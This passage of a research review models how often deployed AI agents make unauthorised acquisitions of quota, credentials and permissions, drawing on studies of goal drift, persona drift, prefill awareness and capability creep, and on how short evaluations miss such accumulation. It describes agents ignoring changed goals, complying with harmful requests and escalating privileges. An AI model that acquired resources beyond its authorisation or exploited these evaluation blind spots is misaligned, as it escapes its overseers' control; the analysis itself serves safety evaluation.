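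In another experiment, GPT-4o mini bought low-emission stocks for 32 steps and was then supposed to switch to profits. It continued for ten steps after the switch before a newer model took over. Most of the newer models identified the goal correctly and put each quarter's new money into profitable stocks. But they didn't sell the low-emission stocks that GPT-4o mini had bought, although the instructions in the prompt were to use the entire budget, including existing holdings.

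A forecast of what an agent holds can miss an excess if it counts only new acquisitions. For example, a server agent could go back to its ordinary rate of new acquisitions after a launch but never return the quota it had collected. In the two-rate model, $p_1$ would equal $p_0$, and the excess would appear only in $g_t$, what each acquisition still contributes at the end.

### Histories that the model wrote itself

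A deployed agent working alone produces its own history, so results from prefilled histories may not carry over to it. Menon and colleagues suspected that models might be more influenced by their own messages, because earlier research found that models can recognise and favour their own writing. They had each model pursue profits for 15 steps, then changed the goal in the system prompt to low emissions and let the same model continue for ten more steps.

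Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. The reasoning version of Sonnet usually did switch, and the GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. The standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had followed GPT-4o mini's drifting history but didn't stay with its own old goal, so susceptibility to one kind of history didn't predict susceptibility to the other.

The experiment doesn't show whether authorship caused the difference, because Menon and colleagues didn't repeat it with the same trades presented as another model's. The earlier trades were also correct when the model made them, unlike an unauthorised acquisition. The researchers edited the original system prompt without announcing the change, so a model that stayed with the old goal may not have detected the new one.

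*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* makes a more direct comparison, though in a setting far from acquisition. In the 2026 study, nine models played the controller in recorded dialogues, with either their own earlier replies or the true ones in the history. Under light prompts, the choice of history made no difference. Under an over-specified prompt, a model that gave a bare acknowledgement, such as "Roger", became more likely to give another, and its replies moved away from the correct ones within ten turns. When the true history was restored, the model gave the right instructions again. This improvement may not come only from removing the bad replies, because the true history also contains good examples. Still, the result suggests that a model's own history can start a run of similar failures under one prompt and have no such effect under another.

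Another weakness of prefilled histories is that a model may be able to tell that somebody else wrote them. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, gave models histories full of misaligned actions, let them continue, and then asked whether they had written the earlier turns. In 88% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 said it hadn't. The researchers couldn't measure how often Opus would wrongly disown its own misaligned actions, because such actions are difficult to elicit and the study had no comparable examples. On a coding benchmark, though, Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly disowned most of its own successful runs.

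The researchers had a proper control in a much milder test. They asked Opus 4.5 about harmless preferences, such as whether it preferred independent or blockbuster games, and inserted text arguing for the option it normally rejected. When asked, Opus correctly disowned 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on how they were made, and never disowned text it had really written. It also often returned to its usual preference without mentioning the tampering.

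If a model treats prefilled acquisitions as somebody else's, an evaluator who uses them will probably underestimate the effect of the model's own acquisitions. But prefilled histories can also lead to overestimates. In experiments by Arike and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs that it conducted from the start, but it sometimes did when it continued GPT-4o mini's runs. The difference usually wasn't statistically significant. Forecasters can't yet correct a prefilled result for authorship, because even the direction of the correction is uncertain.

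### Imitation, permission, consistency and inertia

There are several reasons why a past acquisition might affect later choices, and each suggests a different remedy.

The agent may be imitating what it sees. Language models learn to continue text, and a fourth unauthorised transfer fits a log that already contains three. The arithmetic results support this explanation well, since a model has no other obvious reason to make more mistakes after reading wrong sums. If imitation is responsible, the owner can remove the old transfers from the log or use a model that reasons before acting. But *History Anchors* shows that, under a neutral prompt, several leading models can read three harmful actions and decline to add another, even with reasoning turned off.

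The agent may also infer from the log what its owner permits, as a careful human employee might. If it borrowed quota on Monday and nobody objected, that is some evidence that borrowing is acceptable. Menon and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini followed its goal consistently when the system prompt stated that existing holdings counted as part of the budget, and struggled when the prompt omitted this. Most other models improved little or not at all, so unclear instructions explain only part of the drift. None of these experiments varied whether the owner had approved the earlier action, objected to it or said nothing. Varying this would be an easy way to test the explanation. If the explanation is right, the owner could easily remedy the problem by adding an objection to the log.

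Third, the agent may try to be consistent with its earlier decisions, as people do when they keep investing in a failing project because they chose it. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) tested whether OpenAI's o4-mini does this. The model first gave $10 million to one of two company divisions, then divided another $20 million between them after learning how its choice had turned out. In a comparison group, a predecessor had made the first choice.

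When the first choice of division had turned out badly, o4-mini gave that division slightly less money if it had made the choice itself ($4.65 million on average) than if it had inherited the choice ($5.18 million). In the group where the model made its own choice, the researchers had also told it that its job depended on sound judgment, so pressure to perform may explain the small difference.

Barkett and colleagues got very different results when they told o4-mini that it was an executive who had championed a failing division for more than twenty years and whose stock options depended on it. It then gave the division 69% of a $50 million budget on average. But the commitment was part of an invented backstory, and the executive had a financial reason to protect the division, so the result is weak evidence on whether models become attached to their own past actions. *History Anchors* doesn't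 settle this either, because its large effect appeared when the prompt required consistency. There is little evidence that models favor consistency without being told to.

Finally, the agent may leave things as they are. The unsold stocks in both goal-drift studies fit this explanation, although selling them may also have been harder than placing new money. Inertia makes old acquisitions last without making new ones more likely. The owner could counter this by giving every loan of quota an expiry date, which would work even if the agent never thought about returning anything.

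### Restraint, and the missing experiment

An acquisition could also make the next one less likely. An agent that has obtained enough quota may not need more, or it may recognise that it broke a rule and report it. If the rate fell from 1% to 0.1% after the first acquisition, the expected count over 200 opportunities would be about 1.0 instead of 2.0. The nearest published evidence of such restraint is the slight reduction in o4-mini's second investment, but that was a bad investment the model was allowed to make.

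A history of restraint may also make further restraint more likely. With the "consistent" prompt and a safe history, none of Rodríguez Salgado's 17 models chose a harmful action in more than 8% of scenarios. This resembles the buildup of restrained balls in the urn. But the prompt asked for consistency here too, so nobody knows how much a month of declining to take quota would help an agent stay restrained without such an instruction.

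No published experiment appears to measure what a model does after its own acquisitive actions. Neither the terminal tasks of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues nor the published totals from *SysAdmin* show whether one acquisitive action made another more likely.

An experimenter can test this directly by saving an agent's state and running the next decision many times. Suppose the server agent reaches an opportunity with a clean record and acquires in 1% of samples. About 10,000 samples would then yield 100 continuations in which it had acquired something, and the experimenter could compare these with 100 in which it had declined. All of them would have the same past up to that decision, and the agent would have produced every later action itself. If the two-rate model were right, the first group would make about ten acquisitions at the next opportunity and the second group about one. Taking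 back the resource in some of the continuations, while leaving the record in place, would help to show whether the resource or the record was responsible for any increase.

Until someone runs such a test, a forecaster has to guess $p_1$, and the forecast depends heavily on that guess. With $p_0$ at 1% and 200 opportunities, the expected number of acquisitions is 3.1 if the rate rises to 2% after the first acquisition, 12.2 if it rises to 10%, and 58 if it rises to 50%.

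## Does a long session change choices even without earlier acquisitions?

In the two-rate model, an agent's acquisition rate stays at $p_0$ until its first acquisition, however long it has been working. But by opportunity 150, a server agent has a long record of commands and logs in its context, or a summary of one, while an evaluator's probe may contain only a few paragraphs. This difference in context might change the agent's choices even if it has acquired nothing so far.

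The timing of any change in an agent's acquisition rate strongly affects how well an early measurement predicts the total. Suppose two agents both have a rate of 1% in a fresh context. The first agent's rate jumps to 2% after five opportunities and stays there. The second agent's rate rises steadily from 1% at the first opportunity to 3% at the 200th. Each agent makes about four acquisitions over 200 opportunities, twice as many as the fresh rate predicts. An evaluator who measured their rates after five opportunities would forecast 4.0 acquisitions for the first agent but only 2.1 for the second.

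### A direction for the default character

No published study seems to have measured how a rate of acquisition changes over a session. The nearest research is on persona drift, in which a model moves away from its default character or manner over a long context. For chat models, that default is the helpful, fairly cautious assistant that developers train them to be. Researchers can measure drift by asking a model the same questions at intervals and comparing the answers. They can also measure how far its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, have moved along some direction.

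Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for such a direction in the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

1. They told each model to play 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost. In each role the model answered 240 questions under five different prompts.
2. They used another model to find and discard answers in which the model hadn't really taken on the role.
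3. They averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get one vector for each role, and did the same for the model's ordinary answers.
4. They subtracted the average role vector from the ordinary one.

The resulting vector, $v$, points from role-play towards the default assistant. A response's position on the axis is the projection $\langle h, v\rangle$, where $h$ is the activation during the response. When the researchers pushed activations away from the assistant end, the models more readily claimed to be a human or another character, so the direction affects behaviour.

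Lu and colleagues then had other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 for each of four subjects. The three models drifted slightly in coding and writing conversations but stayed within the assistant's normal range. They drifted much further in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI.

The difference seems to come from what the users asked. The meaning of each user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the position of the model's next response. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept models near the default, while demands that they describe their inner experience moved them away. The same messages explained only about 10% of the variation in how far a model had moved since its previous response.

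Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and not on its earlier position. If so, a server agent that reads scheduler errors all month should be about as close to its default on day 20 as on day 1. But the regression used only the message as input, and a user's twelfth message reflects the eleven turns before it, so the effect attributed to the message could include some accumulated drift.

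They also tested what happens when activations can't move too far from the assistant end. With $v$ scaled to length 1 and a threshold $\tau$, they changed the activations in several layers to

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min\big(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0\big).$$

If the projection is below $\tau$, the formula adds just enough of $v$ to bring it up to $\tau$; otherwise, it changes nothing. In Qwen and Llama, this reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that impose a harmful persona, without lowering performance on four capability tests. When the researchers replayed conversations with a simulated user who was becoming isolated or delusional, the stabilised models suggested contact with other people or answered more sceptically.

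This is good evidence that position on the axis affects whether a model goes along with a harmful persona, but it doesn't show that a month of server work would create such a persona. None of the three models was a frontier model or used reasoning.

### Personal questions in a 9,643-step coding session

In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured drift in much longer sessions by asking the model questions. They saved the context of a real coding session at 12 positions over 9,643 agent steps, during which the harness compacted the history six times. At each position they copied the context, told the model to set the coding aside, asked one question and discarded the copy, so no question could influence a later answer. A language-model judge scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like).

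For comparison, models also answered the same questions after meaningless filler with the same length and turn structure as the real session. The drift gap is the average score after filler minus the average score after the real session. In one example, a model said it had no favourite programming language after the filler but chose Python after the real session.

The researchers tested 23 models from ten organisations. On five questions about coding and the model itself, 17 of the models had a gap of at least 0.30. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron Super 120B each had a gap of 0.83, the largest among models tested at all 12 positions. Cohere's Command R7B had a negative gap, −0.15. Neither the developer nor the use of reasoning predicted the size of the gap.

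A gap near zero can mean that a model kept the assistant's manner throughout, or that it had little room to drift further from it. Llama 3.3 70B kept the manner, scoring 2.62 after filler and 2.65 after the session. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.88 and 0.93, so it was already far from the assistant's manner after filler.

Ding and colleagues sampled four Claude models more densely over the first 1,500 steps to find out when drift begins. The table gives some of the gaps.

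| Agent step | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
| 1,500 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.12 |

The 95% intervals for the three models that drifted extend about 0.4 or more either side of these values, so the table gives no clear sign of growth after step 25. In a larger study of 57 donated sessions, Claude Sonnet 5's gap was already present at the first checkpoint and shrank slightly as sessions went on. Compaction didn't reset the gap, which changed by an average of only −0.03 over 169 compactions. If acquisition followed the same pattern, the server agent would resemble the one whose rate jumps early, and an evaluator could detect the change by putting a short stretch of real work before each probe.

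The size of the drift is much less certain than its timing. Sonnet 5's average gap was 0.17 under the main judge, but the averages from five judges ranged from −0.12 to 0.17. Newer models also differ widely, with gaps of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and about zero for GPT-6.

The change was mostly in manner and expressed preferences. Among six models that drifted clearly, the average gap was 0.63 on questions about the model's relationship with the user, such as "Are we friends?", but only 0.09 on questions such as "Who are you?". On simple factual questions, 21 of 22 models had no gap.

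Ding and colleagues caution that the main session came from Claude Code, so a GPT or Gemini model was reading a transcript that a Claude model had written. It may have been picking up Claude's manner instead of losing its own. The source does vary across the 57 sessions, 25 of which came from OpenAI's Codex, but they state that drift from a model's own history remains untested for all 23 models.

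### When the two measures disagree

Lu and colleagues found that Qwen 3 32B stayed near its default in coding conversations, but Ding and colleagues found a positive drift gap for the same model in all 57 of their sessions, averaging 0.47. Their sessions were longer, though the timing of the measurement probably matters too. Lu and colleagues measured activations while the model was helping with code, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the work with a personal question.

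The two methods may measure different things. When Ding and colleagues pushed Qwen's activations back towards the assistant end of the axis, the judge's scores fell slightly instead of recovering. A chance to borrow quota arises during technical work, so the coding conversations of Lu and colleagues are the closer match, though 15 turns is a very short session.

A third way to follow drift is to compare the text models write. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. They converted every response into a vector that represents its content and style. When two copies of one model debated each other, the conversations started out similar across models, but each model's conversations gradually moved to a region typical of that model. Each model's conversations reached comparable regions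 with different random seeds or when both copies had a neutral role.

One of the statistics in the study is weaker evidence than it looks. Ko and Geiping take the average squared distance between the final responses of models $A$ and $B$, divide it by the spread of $A$'s own responses, and treat any value above 1 as a sign of separate regions. But that average distance always equals

$$\|\mu_A - \mu_B\|^2 + W_A + W_B,$$

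where $\mu$ is the centre of a model's responses and $W$ their spread. Dividing by $W_A$ gives more than 1 even if both models end in the same place. With equal spreads it would give 2, and four of the eight models scored below that. The repeated runs are better evidence that each model settles in its own way.

When different models debated, some influenced their partners more than others. Claude Haiku's partners took on traits such as its habit of commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence. A server agent that exchanges messages with another team's agent for weeks might therefore settle into different behavior from one that works alone. Ko and Geiping measured style, traits and stated opinions, so it is unknown whether choices about resources settle too. If they do, a very short test could end before the agent reaches the rate at which it acquires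 resources for most of the month.

### Long memories in games about sharing

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, tested something closer to acquisition by giving agents a choice between private and shared gains. Copies of the same model played repeated games with one another for up to 500 rounds. In the public goods game, each of three players gets one point per round and either keeps it or puts it into a pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally among all three. If $k$ players contribute, each contributor ends the round with $0.5k$ points and each player who kept a point ends with $1 + 0.5k$. A contributed point returns only half a point to its contributor, so a player does half a point better by keeping it, whatever the others do. However, each player ends the round with 1.5 points if everyone contributes and only 1 if nobody does.

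The researchers varied how many past rounds the players could see. The table gives the share of choices in which players contributed.

| Model | No history | 2 rounds | 20 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.0% | 75.4% | 13.1% | 4.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.8% | 82.6% | 64.5% | 45.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.2% | 74.0% | 63.1% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.9% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

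Liu and colleagues tested seven models in four games and report that a longer visible history reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 model-game combinations. The drops varied greatly. In the trust game, where two players each choose whether to cooperate, Mistral 7B's cooperation rate fell from 38% to 35% as the history grew from 2 rounds to 80, while Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 51% to 7%. Llama's rate stayed at 100% in the public goods game, so that result would not have predicted its drop in the trust game.

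The column with no history is the closest to a single-decision test, and all four models look selfish in it. That result happens to predict GPT-OSS-120B's play with 80 visible rounds well, but Llama 3.3 70B's play is almost the opposite of what it predicts.

To separate the effects of length and content, the researchers returned to the trust game with 80 visible rounds. They replaced the oldest 78 with invented records of mutual cooperation, keeping the history the same length. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, though less when they left more of the real rounds in place. So the fall in cooperation came mainly from the content of the history rather than its length.

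Session length may still affect the manner of a model's answers. Ding and colleagues found that Sonnet 5's drift gap was about 0.2 when they compared real sessions with filler text, but 0.68 when they compared them with a reference that apparently had no earlier context. Filler alone seems to account for much of the larger gap. Shuffled and unrelated sessions shifted the answers about as much as the original sessions did.

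The games don't isolate the effect of a long session on an agent that has never acquired anything, because the visible rounds included the player's own selfish choices as well as its partners'. The fall in cooperation may therefore come partly from the kind of feedback that a first acquisition could cause. It may also be a reasonable response to a partner who keeps defecting. In another experiment, a player that saw 2 rounds of history played against one that saw 80. With Llama 4 Scout, the short-memory player cooperated in 32% of rounds and the long-memory player in 4%. This suggests that the amount of visible history affects cooperation even within one game, although the long-memory player always had the second seat, which had different payoffs from the first.

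Written reasoning often made the effect worse. With 80 visible rounds, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round of the trust game when it answered without reasoning, but in 7% of rounds when it reasoned first. In the arithmetic experiments, though, reasoning removed self-conditioning. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a reasoning model is less sensitive to its history.

Longer histories could also make repeated runs less alike. In the public goods game, the standard deviation of Llama 4 Scout's cooperation rate over three repeats was 0.2 percentage points with 2 visible rounds and 24 percentage points with 80 visible rounds. Three repeats are too few to estimate a spread well. But if the server agent behaved like this, a forecast with the right average could be far off for any particular month.

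### From a changed manner to more acquisition

These studies suggest that the same model can answer the same question differently after a long session. None of them measured whether a model whose answers had changed took more resources.

The nearest evidence on that link comes from Lu and colleagues. They opened conversations in 2,750 ways, each combining a role with an innocent question, and followed each opening with 440 harmful requests. The further a model's first answer was from the assistant end, the more often it complied with the harmful request, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance from the default explains about 15% to 27% of the variation. The role also mattered, since a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel even though both were about equally far from the default. The study moved models away from the default by assigning them roles, not by having them work for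 a long time.

Ding and colleagues found that after reading their coding session, four Claude models more often broke an instruction to reply with only a single command. But when three models had to continue the work with tools, they made more accurate tool calls after this session than after an unrelated one of the same length. The researchers attribute this improvement to useful information about the task rather than to drift. So a session that changes a model's manner in chat may not make its actions worse, and may even improve them.

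Restoring a model's manner wouldn't necessarily restore its choices either. A reminder of about 78 tokens raised Sonnet 5's average score from 1.54 to 2.91. But the reminder was that the model had no aesthetic preferences, and the questions that followed were about its preferences. This doesn't test whether the model would still wait for approval before borrowing quota.

A long session could also make an agent less acquisitive. In the terminal tasks of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, the model took most deliberate shortcuts after trying the official route, which suggests that persistence was part of the cause. Helpful assistants are expected to be persistent, so an agent that drifted away from that role might report a shortage and stop sooner. A longer history may also contain more information about who owns which quota and which requests the finance department has refused. In the public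 goods game, two rounds of history moved Llama 3.3 70B from almost never contributing to almost always contributing.

Ding and colleagues' method could settle the question if the evaluator replaced the personal question with a job that doesn't fit under the quota cap. The saved contexts would have to come from the agent's own runs and contain no acquisitions. If the rate in a fresh context is 1%, the agent would make about four acquisitions in 200 opportunities if a long session doubled the rate, and about one if it halved it.

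## How do resources already held change what is acquired next?

By opportunity 150, the server agent may have more quota and permissions than it started with. The extra quota and permissions can affect how much it can take next and how often it gets the chance, even if the model never changes. Holding the agent's acquisition rate at 5% of opportunities, regardless of its history or session length, isolates this effect. The agent then makes five acquisitions on average in 100 opportunities, but its final holdings depend on the rules of the company's cloud account.

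### Adding, doubling and lapsing

Suppose the agent starts with one unit of quota, equal to ten GPUs. Under the simplest rule, each acquisition permanently adds one unit, so after $n$ opportunities the agent holds $1 + np$ units on average.

Under a second rule, each acquisition doubles the agent's holdings. This could happen if the cloud provider let an account request an increase of up to 100% of its current cap. At each opportunity, holdings double with probability $p$ and otherwise stay the same, which multiplies the mean by $2p + (1-p) = 1 + p$. After $n$ opportunities,

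$$E[H_n] = (1+p)^n.$$

Under a third rule, each acquisition adds one unit, but every unit the agent holds, including the first, has a chance $\delta$ of lapsing at each opportunity. The mean then follows

$$E[H_{t+1}] = (1-\delta)\,E[H_t] + p.$$

The agent's average holding stops changing when average losses equal average gains, which happens at $p/\delta$ units. If $\delta$ is 2%, the average settles at 2.5 units.

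| Opportunities | Adding: mean units | Doubling: mean units | Doubling: median units | Lapsing: mean units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 3.5 | 11.5 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 6 | 131.5 | 32 | 2.3 |
| 200 | 11 | 17,293 | 1,024 | 2.5 |

The three means are nearly the same after ten opportunities, so an evaluator who watched only short runs would have trouble telling which rule applied. A more precise estimate of $p$ wouldn't help, because $p$ is 5% in every column.

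The effect of an error in $p$ also depends on the rule. If the true rate is 6% instead of 5%, mean holdings after 100 opportunities are 7 units instead of 6 under the adding rule, 2.7 instead of 2.3 under the lapsing rule, and 339 instead of 131.5 under the doubling rule.

### Why most runs end below the mean

With doubling, the mean after 100 opportunities is 131.5 times the starting amount, but the median is only 32 times. Clark University's *Random multiplicative processes*, a teaching page, gives formulas for both the mean and the most probable value of such a process. If each step multiplies the total by $x_1$ with probability $p$ and by $x_2$ with probability $q = 1-p$, the most probable value after $N$ steps is

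$$\left(x_1^{\,p}\,x_2^{\,q}\right)^N.$$

If each acquisition doubles the agent's holdings and every other decision leaves them unchanged, five acquisitions turn one unit into $2^{5} = 32$. Two more doublings than the expected five add 96 units to the total, while two fewer subtract only 24, so the mean is higher than the median. About 87% of runs end below the mean. Fewer than 3% of runs contain ten or more acquisitions, but those runs contribute almost half of the mean.

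Marsili, Maslov and Zhang, in *Dynamical Optimization Theory of a Diversified Portfolio*, analyse the same effect in stock prices. When random factors multiply a quantity repeatedly, its mean always grows faster than its median. In the doubling example, the mean grows by 5% per opportunity and the median by about 3.5%. They argue that an investor who holds only one stock should care about the median's growth rate, because the investor gets only one outcome and is very unlikely to reach the mean.

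The owner of a single server agent who wants to know what will probably happen this month needs the typical outcome. A company with thousands of agents may care more about the mean, because a few very large holdings would make up much of the total. Anyone worried about a rare, very large accumulation needs the chance of exceeding some limit, which neither the typical outcome nor the mean provides.

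The mean is also difficult to estimate from full runs. A sample of 20 runs has a 56% chance of including none with ten or more acquisitions, and its average will then probably be far too low. As the sample grows, it starts to include a few of these rare runs, and the average can rise and fall sharply before it settles.

The gap between the mean and the median is smaller when each acquisition adds less. If an acquisition adds 10% to holdings instead of doubling them, the mean after 100 opportunities is 1.65 times the starting amount and the median is 1.61 times. A limit on total holdings also narrows the gap. If the company has only 1,000 GPUs, or 100 units, the mean under the doubling rule falls from 131.5 units to 43, but the median stays at 32 because the typical run never reaches the limit.

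A company may also revoke everything at once. Suppose that, at each opportunity, there is a chance $r$ that an audit returns the agent to its starting quota, and that otherwise its holdings grow by an average factor of $\mu$. *Stochastic multiplicative processes with reset events* derives that the mean settles only if $\mu(1-r)$ is below 1, in which case it approaches

$$\frac{r}{1-(1-r)\mu}$$

times the starting amount. Under the doubling rule, $\mu$ is 1.05. If the chance of an audit is 10%, mean holdings settle at about 1.8 units. If it is 2%, $\mu(1-r)$ is 1.029 and the mean grows without limit, even though about half of the runs have only one or two units at any given time.

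A long log from one such account could still be misleading. In an example from *Fat Tails and Black Swans* (2021), the mean of a process with resets should settle in about 100 steps, but the average of the simulated values is still far from that mean long afterwards.

### Opportunities that holdings open or close

So far the number of opportunities has been the same under every rule. But an acquisition can also create more opportunities, as the approval right did in run B. A credential might do this by giving the agent access to systems it couldn't reach before. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "capability creep" for access that builds up over successive tool calls beyond what any single task requires. Controls that check one call at a time miss this buildup because each call is authorised.

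Suppose the server agent handles 200 tasks, and one in ten initially offers an opportunity to acquire something. Its first acquisition is a credential, and after that half of its tasks offer an opportunity. The agent still acquires at 5% of opportunities, but its rate per task rises from 0.5% to 2.5%. Applied to tasks, the two-rate formula from earlier gives an expected 2.5 acquisitions, compared with 1.0 if the rate per task had stayed at 0.5%.

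If the company's log recorded only tasks and acquisitions, an analyst might conclude that the first acquisition had made the model five times as willing to acquire. To avoid this mistake, the log must also record the opportunities the agent declined. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) draws the same distinction between opportunity and willingness, noting that permissions agents gathered over as many as 64 earlier harmless tasks can change later outcomes without making the model more inclined to attempt harmful actions.

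Holdings can also remove opportunities to acquire more. The agent may have all the quota it can use or reach a hard limit, or somebody may notice an acquisition and block any more. The table gives the expected number of acquisitions in each case, assuming the agent still acquires at 5% of the remaining opportunities.

| What closes further opportunities | 100 initial opportunities | 200 initial opportunities |
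|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 10 |
| One acquisition meets the agent's need | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| The account reaches its limit after three | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Each acquisition has a 20% chance of leading to a block | 3.2 | 4.3 |

In the last case, the expected number of acquisitions cannot exceed five, however long the run, because each acquisition has a one-in-five chance of being the last.

An isolated probe measures none of these effects, because it starts from holdings the evaluator chose and ends when the model makes its choice. The evaluator doesn't learn which other systems the model could enter after taking a credential, or whether the quota it took would have met its needs for the rest of the month. Repeating the probe many times would improve the estimate of $p$ in that one situation but wouldn't show how the situation changes.

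### Early and late acquisitions

An acquisition that opens opportunities matters more if it comes early. In the example with 200 tasks, a credential adds two percentage points to the chance of an acquisition at every remaining task. Taking it at task 20 adds an average of 3.6 acquisitions over the remaining 180 tasks, while taking it at task 180 adds only 0.4 over the remaining 20.

The order of acquisitions also matters when they are of different kinds. An agent that starts with one unit, adds another and then doubles its holdings ends with four units. If it doubles first and then adds one, it ends with three. A forecast based only on the number of acquisitions would give the same total for both runs.

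When every acquisition adds a permanent, fixed amount, the order of acquisitions does not affect final holdings. However, the agent has longer to use what it acquires early. For example, ten GPUs taken at opportunity 20 of 200 are available for nine times as long as ten taken at opportunity 180.

If quota lapses, late acquisitions contribute more to final holdings than early ones. With a 2% chance of lapsing at each opportunity, a unit taken at opportunity 20 has a 2.6% chance of surviving to opportunity 200, while one taken at opportunity 180 has a 67% chance. This assumes that quota lapses only under the company's rules. If the agent is supposed to return quota itself but is reluctant to give up old holdings, as in the goal-drift experiments, early acquisitions would last longer.

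### Simulations in which accumulation is the job

Several simulations track how much money agents make when running a business. These simulations measure skill, not a tendency to take more than a task needs, because the agent is told to make as much money as it can. A forecaster can't estimate $p$ from them, but they show how totals behave when earlier gains and losses affect later ones.

In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), each model ran a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a daily fee of $2. The score was the model's final net worth, including unsold stock. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average score over five runs was $2,218, but in its worst run it sold nothing and ended with $476.

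Gemini 1.5 Flash made a modest profit on average, ending with $572, but four of its five runs failed within days without a sale. Those four can't have ended with more than $500 each, so the other run must have ended with at least $859. These models are now old, but the results are a simple example of a mean that describes none of the runs well.

Backlund and Petersson also varied GPT-4o mini's starting balance. With $100 instead of $500, it sold far fewer items, since it had less time to buy stock and make sales before the daily fee used up its money. With $2,500 it sold slightly more, but the results varied too much between runs for a clear conclusion. So an agent's initial holdings can limit what it later achieves, though larger holdings don't necessarily help.

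Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026), in *CEO-BENCH*, gave agents a simulated software company for 500 days, with $1 million in cash. The simulator's formula for new customers includes both of the effects described above. With several other multipliers left out, it is

$$\text{expected new customers} = R\,D\,(\text{advertising} + \text{referrals}),$$

where $R$ is the company's reputation and $D$ falls as it wins more of the market. Existing customers bring referrals, which makes further growth easier, but they also leave fewer people to win over. If cash falls below zero, the company goes bankrupt and the run ends.

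In the best run by Claude Fable 5, cash fell from $1 million to about $626,000 by day 30 while the agent paid for advertising, product development and computing capacity. A forecaster who extended that decline in a straight line would have predicted bankruptcy around day 80, but the agent finished with $12.6 million. A separate 50-day version would also have suggested poor results, since no model tested in it finished with more than its starting cash. But those agents knew they had only 50 days, so their results aren't equivalent to the first 50 days of a longer run.

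Chen and colleagues ran each model three times with the same random seed. GPT-5.6 Sol ended one run with $11.3 million and went bankrupt at around day 190 in the other two. If the bankrupt runs count as zero, its mean is $3.8 million and its median is zero. Three runs are too few to estimate the mean or median of future runs, but they show that the same model can end with very different totals from the same initial situation.

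Forecasts based on early results can also overestimate later growth. In *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), five models managed 20 vending machines with a shared warehouse for 180 simulated days. All 15 runs ended with more than the starting cash, but in 13 of them daily asset growth was lower in days 136 to 165 than in days 16 to 45. A forecast that assumed early gains would keep compounding would therefore have overestimated most of the totals. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, higher warehouse and visit costs offset most of an increase in gross profit. Shi and colleagues caution that market conditions and inventories also changed between the two periods, so the comparison can't show why growth slowed in general.

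The spread between runs varied by model here too. The standard deviation of final assets was 45.6% of the mean for Kimi K3 but about 11% for GPT-6.1 Sol, GLM-5.3-Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each figure comes from only three runs.

Large totals in these simulations don't require a language model. In the 500-day software company simulation, a program following fixed rules for prices, spending and capacity ended with $15.8 million, more than any of the language models.

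## How well have short tests predicted longer runs?

Early results in the business simulations were often a poor guide to final totals, but the agents were supposed to make money. A better check on the constant-rate forecast would use behavior the agent was supposed to avoid. Three studies from 2026 report how many runs contained such a failure after a short stretch and after a longer one, though none of them measured acquisition.

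*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) tested eight older or small models on a version of the marshmallow test, in which psychologists offered children one treat now or two later. At each of 20 steps, the model could claim one marshmallow, which ended the run, or keep waiting for two. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) and *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) gave agents workplace tasks in which a simulated user pressed them to break a rule, and counted the runs in which the agent broke it.

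If a share $F_a$ of runs contains a failure within $a$ turns, a constant rate per turn predicts that the share within $b$ turns will be

$$F_b = 1-(1-F_a)^{b/a}.$$

The table shows this formula's forecasts for the three studies, the server tasks of Azarm and colleagues, and two models from *PropensityBench*, where the safe tool kept failing. The forecasts are calculated from the published short-test results, and the researchers didn't make them.

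| Study and behaviour | Distance from acquisition | Short result | Constant-rate forecast (arithmetic) | Longer result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bogdanov and colleagues: claiming the small reward | far: the rules allow it, and it ends the run | 6.2% at the first minute | 72% in 20 steps | 17.6% |
| Jia and colleagues: unsafe conduct under pressure | medium: one of 16 categories is privilege escalation | 43.3% within 4 turns | 76% within 10 turns | 49.4% |
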